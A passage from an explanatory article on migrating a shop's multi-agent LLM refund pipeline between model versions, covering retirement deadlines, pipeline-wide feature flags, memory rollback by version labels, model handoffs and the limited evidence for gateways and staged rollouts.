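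Sudhanshu Bist, who heads platform infrastructure engineering at the freelance marketplace Upwork, is also cautious about switching models in production. Marshall reports him saying at a VentureBeat event that he would let a small model finish a larger one's task in a coding challenge, but would "probably stick to the existing model" in a production system.

Any case still open when its model is retired will need a handoff, so the shop has to stop starting cases on that model before the retirement date. Anthropic will retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027. If the shop's cases can last 21 days, it has to stop starting them on that model by January 1. That leaves 39 of the 60 days' notice, beginning November 23 and including some of a retailer's busiest weeks.

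### Two versions at work together

During the rollout, the shop has to decide which version handles each case. GitLab's teams each manage the flag for their own feature, which makes sense when the features are separate. Giving each agent in a pipeline its own flag would cause serious problems because the agents depend on one another.

If each of the shop's four agents independently used the new model in 5% of cases, the share of cases with a mixture of old and new agents would be

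$$1 - 0.95^4 - 0.05^4 \approx 18.5\%$$

That is about 370 cases a day in combinations the shop may never have tested. A case with all four agents new, which is what the shop wants to test, would occur once every 80 days. Using one flag for the whole pipeline avoids this. If the shop wants a mixed team, such as a new writer with the old checker, it should choose that combination deliberately and test it as its own version.

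Assigning versions by customer is better than by case, because a customer with two broken items then gets consistent treatment and only one version writes notes about that customer. The two versions would still share general advice, such as a note about a new kind of forged receipt, so the shop can keep the new version's advice in a separate file until the rollout succeeds.

The old agents must also be able to read whatever the new ones write. If the new checker stores its reasons as accounting codes and the old checker is set up to read sentences, the old checker won't be able to use those notes after a rollback. The shop should postpone changing its record format until it no longer expects to roll back.

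### Rolling back a pipeline that has already acted

Turning off the flag sends new cases to the old pipeline. This restores the old behavior only if the old prompts and scaffold come back with the old model. Prompts rewritten for the new model may do worse with the old one.

The memory needs separate treatment. Suppose the new checker was too lenient and wrote "reliable customer, no photo needed" on 40 accounts. After the rollback, the old checker will read those notes and may waive the photo too. Restoring the memory from a copy made before the rollout would remove the notes, but it would also erase every fact recorded since, including which refunds the shop has paid. If each note is labeled with the version that wrote it, the shop can remove the new version's judgments and keep its facts.

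Labels don't identify every bad note. An agent on the old version may have read a bad note during the rollout and written another based on it, which will carry the old version's label. Keeping each customer on one version makes this less likely. Otherwise the shop has to record which notes an agent read before writing each new one.

Software can't undo most of the new pipeline's real-world actions. The shop can pay the rest of a refund that was too small and write again to a customer it wrongly refused. It probably won't ask a customer it overpaid to return the money. After two and a half days at 5%, staff could read all of the roughly 250 decisions.

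The operator also has to decide which model finishes the cases that the new pipeline has begun. Leaving them with the new pipeline exposes those customers to the fault, so the old model will often have to take over. In the handoff experiments by Ganz and colleagues, a weaker model did better with a stronger model's record than without it, but the stronger model had not been withdrawn for bad behavior. After such a withdrawal, the shop would want to pass on the facts in the new model's record and leave out its judgments.

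A rollback also requires the old model to still be available. Once OpenAI or Anthropic has retired it, the rollback fails with an error, so the operator can see what happened. If a Gemini name has been rerouted to a newer model, the rollback may appear to succeed even though the newer model is answering. The operator should rerun a few cases on which the two versions are known to differ before trusting that the old behavior is back.

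### Which practices have evidence behind them

Most developers in Kim's data switched models late even though every retirement was announced in advance, which is good reason not to rely on a provider's announcement. Kim proposes an automatic check that compares the model names in the code with the providers' published retirement dates and blocks new releases as a deadline approaches. OpenAI makes this easier by including a shutdown date in the list of models that software can request. The proposal is sensible, but Kim didn't test it.

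The evidence for using a gateway, a software layer that lets an operator change models in one place, is weaker than the popularity of gateways suggests. Projects that already had a gateway migrated late 70% of the time, compared with 72% for those without one. The typical fix was larger with a gateway (four files and 20 added lines) than without one (two files and eight lines), although Kim concludes that a gateway makes the fix smaller. Larger projects are probably more likely to have a gateway, so this difference doesn't show that gateways add work, but the study gives no clear sign that they reduce it.

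Going through one model retirement didn't help projects much with the next. Among 85 projects that went through at least two, 73% of first migrations and 73% of later ones were late, although the later fixes came sooner after the shutdown.

Staged rollouts, shadow runs and rollback plans rest mostly on engineering judgment. GitLab and Anthropic both introduce changes gradually, but neither reports how many regressions this caught or how many customers it protected. The arithmetic supports starting a rollout at a small percentage when results arrive late, but it doesn't show whether 5% is a better start than 1%, or how often a shadow run finds a problem that the offline suite missed. An operator could measure how many faults each stage catches by planting known faults in a test copy of its pipeline and recording the stage at which staff noticed each one.
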